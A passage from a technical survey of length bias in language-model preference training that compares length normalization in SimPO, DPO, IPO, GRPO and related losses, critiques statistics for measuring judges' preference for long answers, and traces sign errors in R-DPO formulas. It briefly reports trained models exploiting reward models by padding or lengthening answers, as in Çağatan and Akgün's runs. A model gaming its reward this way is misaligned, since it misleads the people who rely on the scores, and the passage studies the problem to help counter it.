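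Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that the model wrote long, repetitive text when they removed the division by length from their method, even though the sum penalizes long answers. Suppose a labeler preferred the padded answer. If the short answer's probability stays the same, the padded answer's average has to rise from −0.5 to −0.1 to make the sums equal, which means raising the typical token's probability from 0.61 to 0.90. If the labeler preferred the short answer instead, its sum is already 16 higher, so the pair affects training much less. The pairs with long winners therefore have the most influence on training.

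### SimPO's objective

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues proposed, is probably the best-known length-normalized loss. Its reward is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no frozen copy of the model to compare with. The loss also includes a margin $\gamma$, the amount by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one:

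$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which are within the ranges that worked well for Meng and colleagues, the expression inside $\sigma$ is −1 and the loss is 1.31 if both Berlin answers have an average of −0.5. If training raises the preferred answer's average to −0.3 and lowers the rejected one's to −0.9, the expression becomes 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.60.

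These numbers are the same whichever answer the labeler preferred. If the labelers preferred padded answers, SimPO trains the model to pad. Normalization stops the number of tokens from affecting the score directly, but it can't remove the labelers' preference for long answers from the training data.

Meng and colleagues also chose the average log-probability because it is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text. DPO's reward is not close to that quantity, and after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

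### DPO with and without averaging

DPO adds up how far each token's log-probability has shifted from its value in the frozen copy. These shifts start at zero, so a long answer starts with no disadvantage. The following table shows the scores if training then raises the log-probability of every token in both Berlin answers by 0.05, from −0.5 to −0.45. The scores leave out the constant $\beta$.

| Score | Short answer (8 tokens) | Padded answer (40 tokens) |
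|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.6 | −18 |
| Average log-probability (SimPO) | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Sum of shifts (DPO) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Average shift (averaged DPO) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The padded answer is far behind on the plain sum but ahead on DPO's score, because the same small change counts 40 times instead of 8. If training had lowered every token by 0.05, the padded answer would be behind on DPO's score as well. So DPO's sum magnifies changes to the longer response in either direction. Whether this encourages long answers depends on how often the preferred responses in the data are the longer ones. (Park and colleagues' length penalty keeps this sum, so it isn't a normalization in this sense.)

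Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, worked out a version of DPO that averages the shifts. They first replace the frozen copy's probability for each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the same as averaging the logarithms. They then solve the usual reinforcement learning objective relative to this averaged model, and finally undo the averaging. With $s(y)$ for the summed shift, as before, the reward becomes

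$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\, s(y) + (\text{a term that depends only on } x)$$

The leftover term cancels within each pair, as it does in ordinary DPO.

SimPO's division by length has no such derivation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the rest of SimPO's reward from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output, but describes the division and the margin as practical additions. A derivation doesn't show that a method produces better responses, though. Grinsztajn and colleagues chose their averaging step because they wanted a loss that didn't depend on length.

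Averaging also changes what $\beta$ means. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tried several values of $\beta$ for each loss. They write that the averaged versions did best at ten times the original value, but the values in their appendix differ by a factor of thirty (0.1 and 3 for DPO). Thirty is more plausible because summaries in Park and colleagues' Reddit dataset average 35 to 38 tokens, so dividing by length shrinks the score by about that factor, and $\beta$ has to grow to compensate. An experiment that switches from a sum to an average and keeps the old $\beta$ therefore changes both the length normalization and the effective strength of $\beta$.

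### Do the responses get shorter?

*A practical analysis of human alignment with PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a length-normalized version of DPO reduced the average response length.

In Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment, models trained with the averaged losses at first wrote shorter summaries than models trained with the ordinary losses, but their summaries reached a higher peak length by the end of the second pass through the data. Some summaries ended in long strings of punctuation. The researchers saw this with every loss and found it more pronounced with the averaged ones, although the longest string in their printed examples comes from ordinary DPO.

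Over the first one and a half passes, before this set in, models trained with the averaged losses achieved higher rewards at a given length. But the rewards came from the same reward model that labeled the training pairs, and no person judged the summaries. A paper could report that averaging shortens or lengthens responses, depending on when the researchers stopped training.

Meng and colleagues say that length normalization prevents length exploitation. Their main evidence is the correlation between a response's length and the average log-probability that a trained model gives it, measured on responses held out from training.

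| Training method | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| SimPO without length normalization | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
| SimPO | 0.34 |

SimPO's correlation is about the same as the SFT model's. However, the correlation describes how the model scores existing text and, according to a footnote in the paper, doesn't fully reflect the length of what the model writes. DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. So the experiments show that SimPO needs its division by length, but not that it produces shorter responses than DPO, which has no such division.

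### Is IPO a sum or an average?

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a variant of DPO that researchers at DeepMind designed to reduce overfitting. While DPO always rewards a wider gap between the two responses, IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. Suppose the padded Berlin answer is the preferred one. If $s$ is a sum, the model can reach the target by raising the log-probability of each of the 40 tokens by 0.125. If $s$ is an average, the average log-probability per token has to rise by 5 relative to the rejected answer. A token with a log-probability of −0.5 can rise by only 0.5 before its probability reaches 1, so the rejected answer's tokens would have to become about 90 times less likely. The same $\beta$ can therefore require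 a small change to the model or a very large one, depending on whether $s$ is a sum or an average.

This ambiguity caused trouble in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. In the release notes for version 0.7.11, reposted as *DPO important fixes*, the developers announced that they had fixed issues with the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results". A later version of the library's documentation, *DPO Trainer*, explains that IPO averages the response's log-likelihoods, "unlike DPO which is summed only", so the fix was apparently a switch from a sum to an average. Argilla's blog post about IPO, *RLHF and alternatives*, told readers to use TRL's development version "due to a discrepancy".

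It is unclear from the release notes whether the fix changed how IPO ranked against DPO. It could easily have done so, because the old and new code behave so differently at the same $\beta$. Comparisons made with the old code may therefore not hold for the new code.

It is also unclear whether IPO's inventors intended the average. Hugging Face's explanation attributes it to the original IPO paper. But Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include that paper's first author, say that its only experiments with IPO were on bandits, which are simple choice problems without text, and that it never discussed averaging. Meng and colleagues write IPO with ordinary summed log-probabilities in their table of methods. A 2026 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation no longer mentions averaging in its entry for IPO. Comparing two IPO results therefore requires checking the code behind each.

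The word "normalized" is ambiguous on that page too. In the entry for the default DPO loss, "the normalized likelihood" must mean normalized by the frozen copy, since DPO sums over tokens. Another option, `sigmoid_norm`, does divide by the number of tokens. The page credits it to SimPO but mentions neither a margin nor dropping the frozen copy, so it may be closer to averaged DPO than to SimPO.

### Can averaging reward short answers?

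Averaging treats long and short responses alike only if their tokens are equally predictable. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that tokens get more predictable as a response goes on, which gives models a shortcut for lowering even a length-normalized loss.

Suppose a rejected response has 40 tokens. The first 8 have an average log-probability of −1, and the other 32, which have more context before them, average −0.4. The average for the whole response is −0.52, but it would be −1 if the response stopped after 8 tokens. Training is supposed to lower this average for rejected responses, and here cutting the response short lowers it without the model learning anything about why the response was bad.

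The argument rests on a conjecture that, for some coherent responses, uncertainty per token falls as length increases. Gupta and colleagues support it with a plot showing that two base models' uncertainty falls as the responses in a common preference dataset get longer. This makes the shortcut plausible, but it doesn't show that trained models cut bad answers short. When the training pairs are fixed, the model can't shorten them and can only change how likely it is to stop at each point in its own responses. The shortcut seems more of a risk when the model writes new training pairs during training.

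Their remedy is a penalty on the probability of the token that ends a response. The penalty grows with the number of tokens by which the response falls short of a target, and in their experiments the target is the longest response to the same prompt. It applies to preferred responses as well as rejected ones. In the Berlin pair, the short answer is 32 tokens below the target, so training would discourage the model from stopping after "1989." even if the labeler had preferred that answer. A method that advertises length control can therefore push towards longer responses. (Gupta and colleagues also offer versions that can favor shorter ones.)

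### How many judgments does a response get?

All of these losses measure length in tokens, but a labeler judges a response as a whole. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a response's *token length*, the number of tokens in it, from its *feedback length*, the number of pieces that the loss compares separately. The padded Berlin answer has a token length of 40 but a feedback length of 1 in DPO, because DPO sums over all the tokens before it applies the logistic function $\sigma$.

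The ADPO method divides each response into pieces, applies $\sigma$ to each pair of pieces, and adds up the losses. Suppose each response has two pieces, and that after multiplying by $\beta$ the preferred response leads by 3 on the first piece and trails by 1 on the second. DPO uses the total of 2, which gives a loss of 0.13. ADPO's loss is 0.05 for the first piece plus 1.31 for the second, or 1.36, because the lead on the first piece can't make up for the deficit on the second.

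The pieces can be fixed in size, such as four tokens each, or fixed in number. With a fixed size, longer responses have more pieces, so they add more terms to the loss. With a fixed number, such as 256, every pair adds the same number of terms regardless of response length. This also stops length from affecting the loss, but without dividing by the number of tokens.

Smaller pieces generally improved the results. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 64.4% with DPO to 68.1% with 256 pieces. But the labels still come from judgments of whole responses. ADPO compares the pieces by position, so it may treat a good opening sentence as worse than another because of a later mistake. Higher accuracy also isn't evidence that the responses got shorter.

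### Dividing by length in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods also divide by length, sometimes to remove a reward for long responses rather than the penalty that a plain sum of log-probabilities puts on them. Çağatan and Akgün trained models with a bonus for varied output, equal to a constant times minus the log-probability of the response, divided by its length. Without the division, the padded Berlin answer would earn a bonus of 20 times the constant and the short one 4 times, so a model could increase its bonus by writing more. The division didn't make training reliable, however. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every version they tried learned to exploit the reward model and failed to beat the SFT model.

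GRPO, the algorithm that doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses in an earlier example, has the model write a group of responses to each prompt. It then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The original version of the loss averages each response's contribution over that response's tokens.

Suppose two wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both get a score of −1 relative to the group. Dividing by length gives each token in the short response a push of −0.01 and each token in the long one a push of −0.001. The model can therefore reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. Among correct responses, the same division gives tokens in shorter responses a stronger push.

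Some later variants divide by a constant or by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token counts as much in a long response as in a short one. Another variant, GSPO, changes the weights that correct for updates to the model since it generated the responses. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it computes them for whole sequences instead of single tokens. Researchers could reasonably call several of these losses length-normalized, but only some of them penalize each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer.

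## How is a judge's taste for long answers measured?

If labelers or a reward model favor long answers, a model trained on their judgments can learn to write long answers, whatever loss is used. Researchers measure how strongly a judge (a reward model, an LLM or a person) favors length in several ways. These measures control for different things, so a positive value can mean that the judge has a length bias, or only that the longer answers were better.

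### Correlation between score and length

The simplest statistic is the correlation between response length and score. It is 1 if scores rise in perfect step with length and 0 if there is no such trend. It does not control for the content of the responses.

Singhal and colleagues reported this correlation in 2023 for reward models trained on three preference datasets. The correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT (answers to general questions, compared by people), 0.55 for Stack (answers to technical questions, compared by upvotes) and 0.67 for RLCD (synthetic conversations).

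They then used these reward models to train Llama-7B models. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted the responses from before and after training into 20-token ranges and compared the rewards within each range. Improvement within the same range made up 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few responses from before and after training fell into the same range. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, the share was 15%.

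Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest when a response has exactly the target length $L$. The table shows how often LLM judges preferred the resulting models' responses to the SFT model's, with average lengths in tokens in brackets. The last column gives results for the longest of eight responses from the SFT model.

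| Dataset | SFT length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

Measured from a tie at 50%, the length-only reward reproduced 6 of the 8 points gained on WebGPT, and slightly more than the whole gain on the other two datasets. But on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses (last column) were longer than the length-only model's and did much worse, so training for length must have changed something besides length that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from reaching the target with repetitive text. Without the penalty, its win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

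The experiment is good evidence that training with these reward models achieved little that training with a length target couldn't, but weak evidence about the judges. It is also old, and newer reward models behave quite differently.

### An unbiased judge with a positive correlation

Suppose a judge grades six answers to the question of why the Berlin Wall fell. Each correct cause takes 20 words to state, and three of the answers also contain 40 words of filler.

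| Answer | Correct causes | Words of filler | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| F | 3 | 40 | 100 |

The judge gives one point per correct cause and ignores length. Its scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and their correlation with length is 0.63, about as high as for the reward models of 2023. A straight line fitted to the six points rises by 0.8 points for every 40 words, although 40 words of filler do not raise the score. The correlation is positive because answers with more causes need more words.

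Here is the same judge next to two biased ones. The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

| How the judge scores | Correlation with length | Accuracy gap | Points gained by adding filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per cause | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| One point per cause and one per 40 words | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
| One point per 40 words only | 1.00 | +100 | 1 |

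Only the filler test separates the unbiased judge from both biased ones. The accuracy gap does not detect the second judge's bias, because that bias is never large enough here to make the judge pick the worse answer.

### Accuracy when the better answer is longer or shorter

The accuracy gap improves on a correlation because it uses pairs in which someone has already chosen the better answer. If longer answers are usually better, a judge that prefers them is usually right, and the gap depends on how the judge does on pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

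Besides missing small biases, the gap has two weaknesses. First, the pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder, for example because the longer answer contains a convincing mistake. Second, the gap depends on the people who labeled the pairs, because a judge with exactly the same length bias would always agree with them and get a gap of zero.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses the gap to study judges that compare answers to questions about images. It also defines a second gap for *informativeness*, which is how much an answer adds beyond a minimal reply. The second gap is the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. In one example, the question is what a park is called, but the picture doesn't show the name. People preferred the answer that admitted this, while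 the judge preferred one that invented a name.

The informativeness gap was larger than the length gap for every judge on both benchmarks. When the answers were made equal in length for four of the judges, the informativeness gaps shrank from 32–61 points to 26–46, so most of the effect didn't depend on one answer being longer.

The paper calls informativeness the root cause of length bias, but this test doesn't show that. Showing it would require equalizing informativeness and checking whether the length gap disappeared. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a length gap as purely a preference for more words, since part of it may be a preference for more claims.

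### The effect of doubling the length

A regression can hold several things fixed at once. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practicing doctors, then scored all the answers on five criteria and ranked them from first to eighth. The regression compared answers to the same question judged by the same model, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list shown to the judge.

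An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average and got 0.59 more rubric points (probably on the paper's 0–5 average, though it also reports sums out of 25). The difference in rank was larger in a second dataset of simulated consultations, at 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how many turns of the conversation the judges saw.

An effect measured per doubling of length is roughly the same in words, characters or tokens, because doubling the number of words also roughly doubles the other two. A figure per 100 tokens would depend on the tokenizer. The number of places still depends on how many answers are in the list, so 1.31 places out of eight isn't comparable with a result from a list of four.

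Adjusting for the model that wrote the answer is also important, because otherwise one excellent model that happens to write long answers could produce the whole effect. But the regression doesn't hold the content of the answers fixed. If a model's longer answers cover more of the drug interactions a doctor needs to know, they should score better, especially since completeness is one of the five criteria. The paper's statement that response length affects evaluation is therefore stronger than its evidence. Ratings from doctors would help, but that part of the study was still incomplete.

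Some regressions make it even harder to isolate length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied how clinicians chose between pairs of language model responses. "Surface" features predicted these choices slightly better than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did, but these features included ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. A complete answer is often a better one, so this comparison alone can't show that the clinicians were biased towards long answers.

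### Rewriting the same answer

A more direct test is to make an answer longer without changing whether it is correct, and see whether the judgment changes. In *One Bias After Another*, a language model wrote correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. It then rewrote the correct ones to be much more verbose, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. It left the incorrect solutions, which averaged 184 words, unchanged.

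The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with much more varied prompts.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
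| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has a clear bias towards length. It picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is much longer than the wrong one, but can't distinguish them when they are similar in length. The other four have the opposite problem. They pick most of the correct solutions that are concise, but more often pick a wrong solution when the correct one is verbose.

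Yet all five correlations in the last column are positive. Taken alone, they would suggest that every model favors long responses, while the rewrites suggest that four of them penalize added text. Both results can be accurate, since the better responses in RewardBench 2 may tend to be longer, or the models may treat length differently in math than elsewhere.

The rewrites keep the question and final answer the same but change more than length. The instructions asked for more explanation and context, so the longer solutions contained more than filler, and the model that wrote them may have introduced mistakes. The rewrites also cover only one kind of task. For a grade-school problem, a reader might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one, although this wouldn't justify ranking a wrong solution above a right one.

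### Reversing which answer is longer

In some datasets, length and quality are so closely linked that most of these statistics are useless. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers to evaluate AI-written documents for 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each document under instructions to make it "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers picked the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer document would have identified it 99.3% of the time.

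An accuracy gap would be nearly meaningless here because the shorter document was supposed to be better in only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons. The lawyers' accuracy also barely changed with the size of the difference in length. They picked the better document in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest differences and 65.7% of those with the largest.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

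$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent document and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker one. If these were 1,500 and 750 words, the new version would have about 2,250. The difference is still 750 words, but the weaker document is now the longer one.

Twelve of the lawyers came back and made 300 of these comparisons. They had originally preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the same pairs, but now preferred it in only 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that reversing the lengths changes nothing else:

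$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the part associated with length and $Q$ is everything else. Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. Length then accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over a 50% tie, though the confidence interval is roughly 44% to 94%.

This 66% shouldn't be called length bias, because the model wrote the new document from scratch rather than padding the old one, and may have used the extra room for useful analysis. Suppose the lawyers don't care about length and prefer whichever document makes more good legal points. The excellent document makes 10 and the original weaker one makes 6. If the 2,250-word version makes 12, the lawyers will switch to it. The excellent document's win rate would fall from 100% to 0%, and the formula would attribute all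 of its original advantage to length.

$L$ could also be too small. If the model became repetitive or made mistakes while trying to reach the target, the lawyers would pick the excellent document more often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation can't separate length bias from substance. A more decisive test would add text to the original weaker document after other lawyers had agreed that the text was useless.

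### Subtracting the average score for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, try to remove length bias from a reward model's scores without retraining the model. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus with a locally weighted regression on the scores of responses with similar lengths, then subtract it.

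They tested this on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The average score rose by 3.11 points, with individual models ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9.2. In one sentence of the paper, the 3.11 is attributed to a variant that also subtracts a length penalty, but the paper's chart gives 2.29 for that variant. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

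The gain in accuracy is better evidence of bias than the drop in correlation. Subtracting the length trend from the scores brings their correlation with length close to zero for almost any judge, biased or not. Accuracy should improve only if the part removed had caused more errors than it prevented.

The method assumes that true quality has no relationship with length, and it can do harm where this is false. Take the unbiased judge from the Berlin example, and subtract the straight line through its six scores:

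| Answer | Correct causes | Words | Original score | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 1 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 60 | 1 | −1.0 |
| C | 2 | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 | 80 | 2 | −0.4 |
| E | 3 | 60 | 3 | 1.0 |
| F | 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.2 |

The correlation is now exactly zero, but the judge prefers an answer that gives two causes in 40 words to one that gives three causes in 100. It also prefers A to D, which has twice as many causes. The correction has given an unbiased judge a bias towards short answers. Huang and colleagues recognize this problem and offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bonus, but someone has to decide how much of the trend is bias.

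Their calibration also helped in training, where they used the calibrated rewards to label preference pairs for DPO. In one of their four setups, a Llama 3 model trained this way averaged 1,867 characters per answer on AlpacaEval, against 2,404 with the original rewards and 1,967 before DPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 51.4%, against 41.8% with the original rewards.

*One Bias After Another* points out another limitation. The calibration fits one trend across all prompts, as the length-controlled win rate does for each model, but in practice a reward model often has to choose between answers to the same prompt. The researchers tested this with 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Before calibration, the average absolute correlation between length and score across their five reward models was 0.316 when they pooled all the answers, but 0.10 within prompts. Much of the pooled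 correlation apparently came from differences between prompts, perhaps because some prompts call for long answers and their answers also tend to get high scores.

Calibration cut the pooled correlation to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly, to 0.116, and was now negative for four of the five models, compared with one before calibration. On math problems, the accuracy of the answers the reward models selected fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. The paper was promoting a rival method, but its comparison shows that a correction can nearly eliminate the pooled correlation without reducing the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones the reward model chooses between.

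### Which statistics show bias?

| Statistic | What it holds fixed | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across prompts | nothing | association |
| Correlation within prompts | the prompt | association |
| Effect of doubling the length | the question, judge, writer and position | association |
| Accuracy gap | which answer should win | bias, if the labels are sound and both groups of pairs are equally hard |
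| Rewrites | the question and final answer | bias, if the added text is useless and correct |
| Length reversal | the stronger answer and the size of the difference | an effect of the longer version, which may be better |
| Accuracy gain from calibration | which answer should win | bias on that benchmark, if the labels are sound |

A paper that calls a judge biased or unbiased should therefore report an accuracy gap, a rewrite test or something equally direct. Length can have a large effect on a judge even when its correlation with the judge's scores is near zero. On math problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards had a correlation of only 0.03 with length within prompts, but its accuracy dropped by 25 points when the correct solutions to such problems became almost three times as long.

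## How do signs get reversed?

With the wrong sign, a length penalty lengthens answers instead of shortening them, and a measure of a judge's bias makes a judge that prefers long answers appear to prefer short ones. The first versions of Park and colleagues' paper and *Judging the Judges* both contained such an error. Later published versions correct it, though a trace remains in *Judging the Judges*.

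### How a penalty becomes a plus sign

Park and colleagues start from the usual objective for RLHF and subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token in the response:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward behind the labelers' choices and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. As in the derivation of DPO, the model that maximizes this objective is the frozen copy with each response's probability reweighted, now by the penalized reward:

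$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and depends only on the request. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta\, s(y) = r(x,y) - \alpha |y| - \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $s(y)$ is again the shift in the response's log-probability. The labelers' choices depend on $r$, so the next step is to solve for it:

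$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + \alpha |y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The length term has moved to the other side of the equation and changed sign. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the $Z$ term, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the loss, which later papers call R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

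The first version of the paper had a minus sign in front of the length term in the last two formulas. The later version has a plus in both, as the formula for $\pi^*$ implies. The mistake is easy to make because a penalty looks as if it should have a minus sign.

The plus sign makes sense if length explains part of the labelers' preference. Suppose labelers choose the padded Berlin answer over the short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The padded answer has 40 tokens and the short one has 8, so with $\alpha = 0.01$, the value Park and colleagues used for dialogue, length accounts for 0.32 of that difference. The model only has to learn the remaining 0.68. With a minus sign, it would have to learn 1.32 instead of the 1 it would learn from ordinary DPO, so the "penalty" would make it favor the padded answer more strongly.

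A larger $\alpha$ can reverse what the model learns. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the length term is 1.6, so the model's target is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The model would shift towards the short answer even though most labelers preferred the padded one. With the minus sign, the target would be 2.6.

### How much the sign matters in training

The sign also determines which pairs influence training most. The gradient of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, which therefore acts as a weight on each pair. At the start of training, both shifts are zero, so $z$ contains only the length term. The table gives the resulting weights for $\alpha = 0.01$.

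| The preferred response is | Plus sign | No length term | Minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| the same length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens shorter | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The model learns most from pairs in which the shorter response won if the sign is plus, or the longer one if it is minus, so the two versions of the formula would train quite different models.

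Both versions of the paper describe the effect correctly in words. They explain that the extra term gives more weight to pairs with a shorter preferred response and less weight to pairs with a longer one. In the first version, this explanation contradicted the formula just above it, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake without redoing the derivation. (The paper also describes the change in weight as proportional to the difference in length, which is only roughly true. A difference of 100 tokens lowers the weight by 0.23, but the next 100 tokens lower it by only 0.15.)

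On average, the preferred responses in the dialogue dataset are only about four tokens longer than the rejected ones, a difference that would change the weight by just 0.01. But the lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so many individual pairs must differ by far more than four.

The code behind the experiments probably had the plus sign. The penalized models wrote shorter answers than ordinary DPO models, which would be surprising if the code had given extra weight to long winners. When the penalty was strong, the trained model's implied rewards also correlated negatively with response length in the dataset. These results are good evidence but not proof, since other details of training also affect length.

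Anyone who reimplements the method also has to check the size of $\alpha$. For the experiments on Reddit summaries, the paper gives 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in others. If the preferred summary is ten tokens longer, its pair starts with a weight of 0.38 when $\alpha$ is 0.05 and less than 0.01 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The larger value would practically remove such pairs from early training.

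A reversed length term is hard to notice from benchmark scores because the model would still learn most of what the labelers preferred, and its raw win rate might rise if the judge favors long answers. In *ConfPO*, the length-penalized model's answers were far longer than the ordinary DPO model's on AlpacaEval but slightly shorter on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval result could suggest a reversed sign, but that error should have made the answers longer on Arena-Hard too.

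### Did later papers copy the minus?

At least two later papers did not. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the penalty over several rounds of training. In most rounds, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the better one, and the model then trained on these pairs. The paper's formula adds the difference in length, because the length term and the term the model learns must add up to the same underlying preference, whatever the value of $\alpha$. When the preferred response is longer, the length term is positive, so the term the model has to learn gets smaller.

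They used an $\alpha$ of 0.02, at which the sign matters even more. A pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer starts at a weight of 0.12 with the plus sign and 0.88 with the minus sign. Their results also suggest that the code was right. After three rounds without the penalty, the model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged about 5,600 characters. With the penalty in the second and third rounds, they averaged 2,045.

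The formula in this paper has a different sign problem. Liu and colleagues call it a loss, but it has no minus sign in front of the logarithm. A program that minimized it as written would teach the model to prefer the rejected responses. The omission is fairly harmless because the resulting model would be so bad that anyone would notice.

The paper also reports the difference between two win rates as if it were a win rate. The text gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled win rate after three rounds as 12%, "far below the raw win rate". The results table lists 45.5% for the length-controlled rate and 57.6% for the raw one, so the 12 is evidently the gap between them in percentage points. Someone who relied on the text would think that training had lowered the model's length-controlled win rate from 17.7%, when it had raised it by almost 28 points.

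Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, compare how strongly different losses push on the preferred and rejected responses. For R-DPO, they give the strength of the push as

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \tilde{m} - \alpha\,\Delta y)$$

Here $\tilde{m}$ is the preferred response's shift in log-probability minus the rejected one's. If $\Delta y$ is the preferred response's length minus the rejected one's, this formula is the corrected version of R-DPO. It contains a minus sign because it describes the gradient of the loss, and taking the gradient reverses every sign inside $\sigma$. For the same reason, SimPO's margin $\gamma$ has a minus sign in the loss and a plus sign in Chen and colleagues' table.

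So the same penalty on length can appear with either sign, depending on the formula:

| Formula | Sign of the length term |
|---|---|
| The objective that training should maximize | minus |
| The labelers' reward, written in terms of the trained model | plus |
| The expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss | plus |
| The expression inside $\sigma$ in the gradient | minus |

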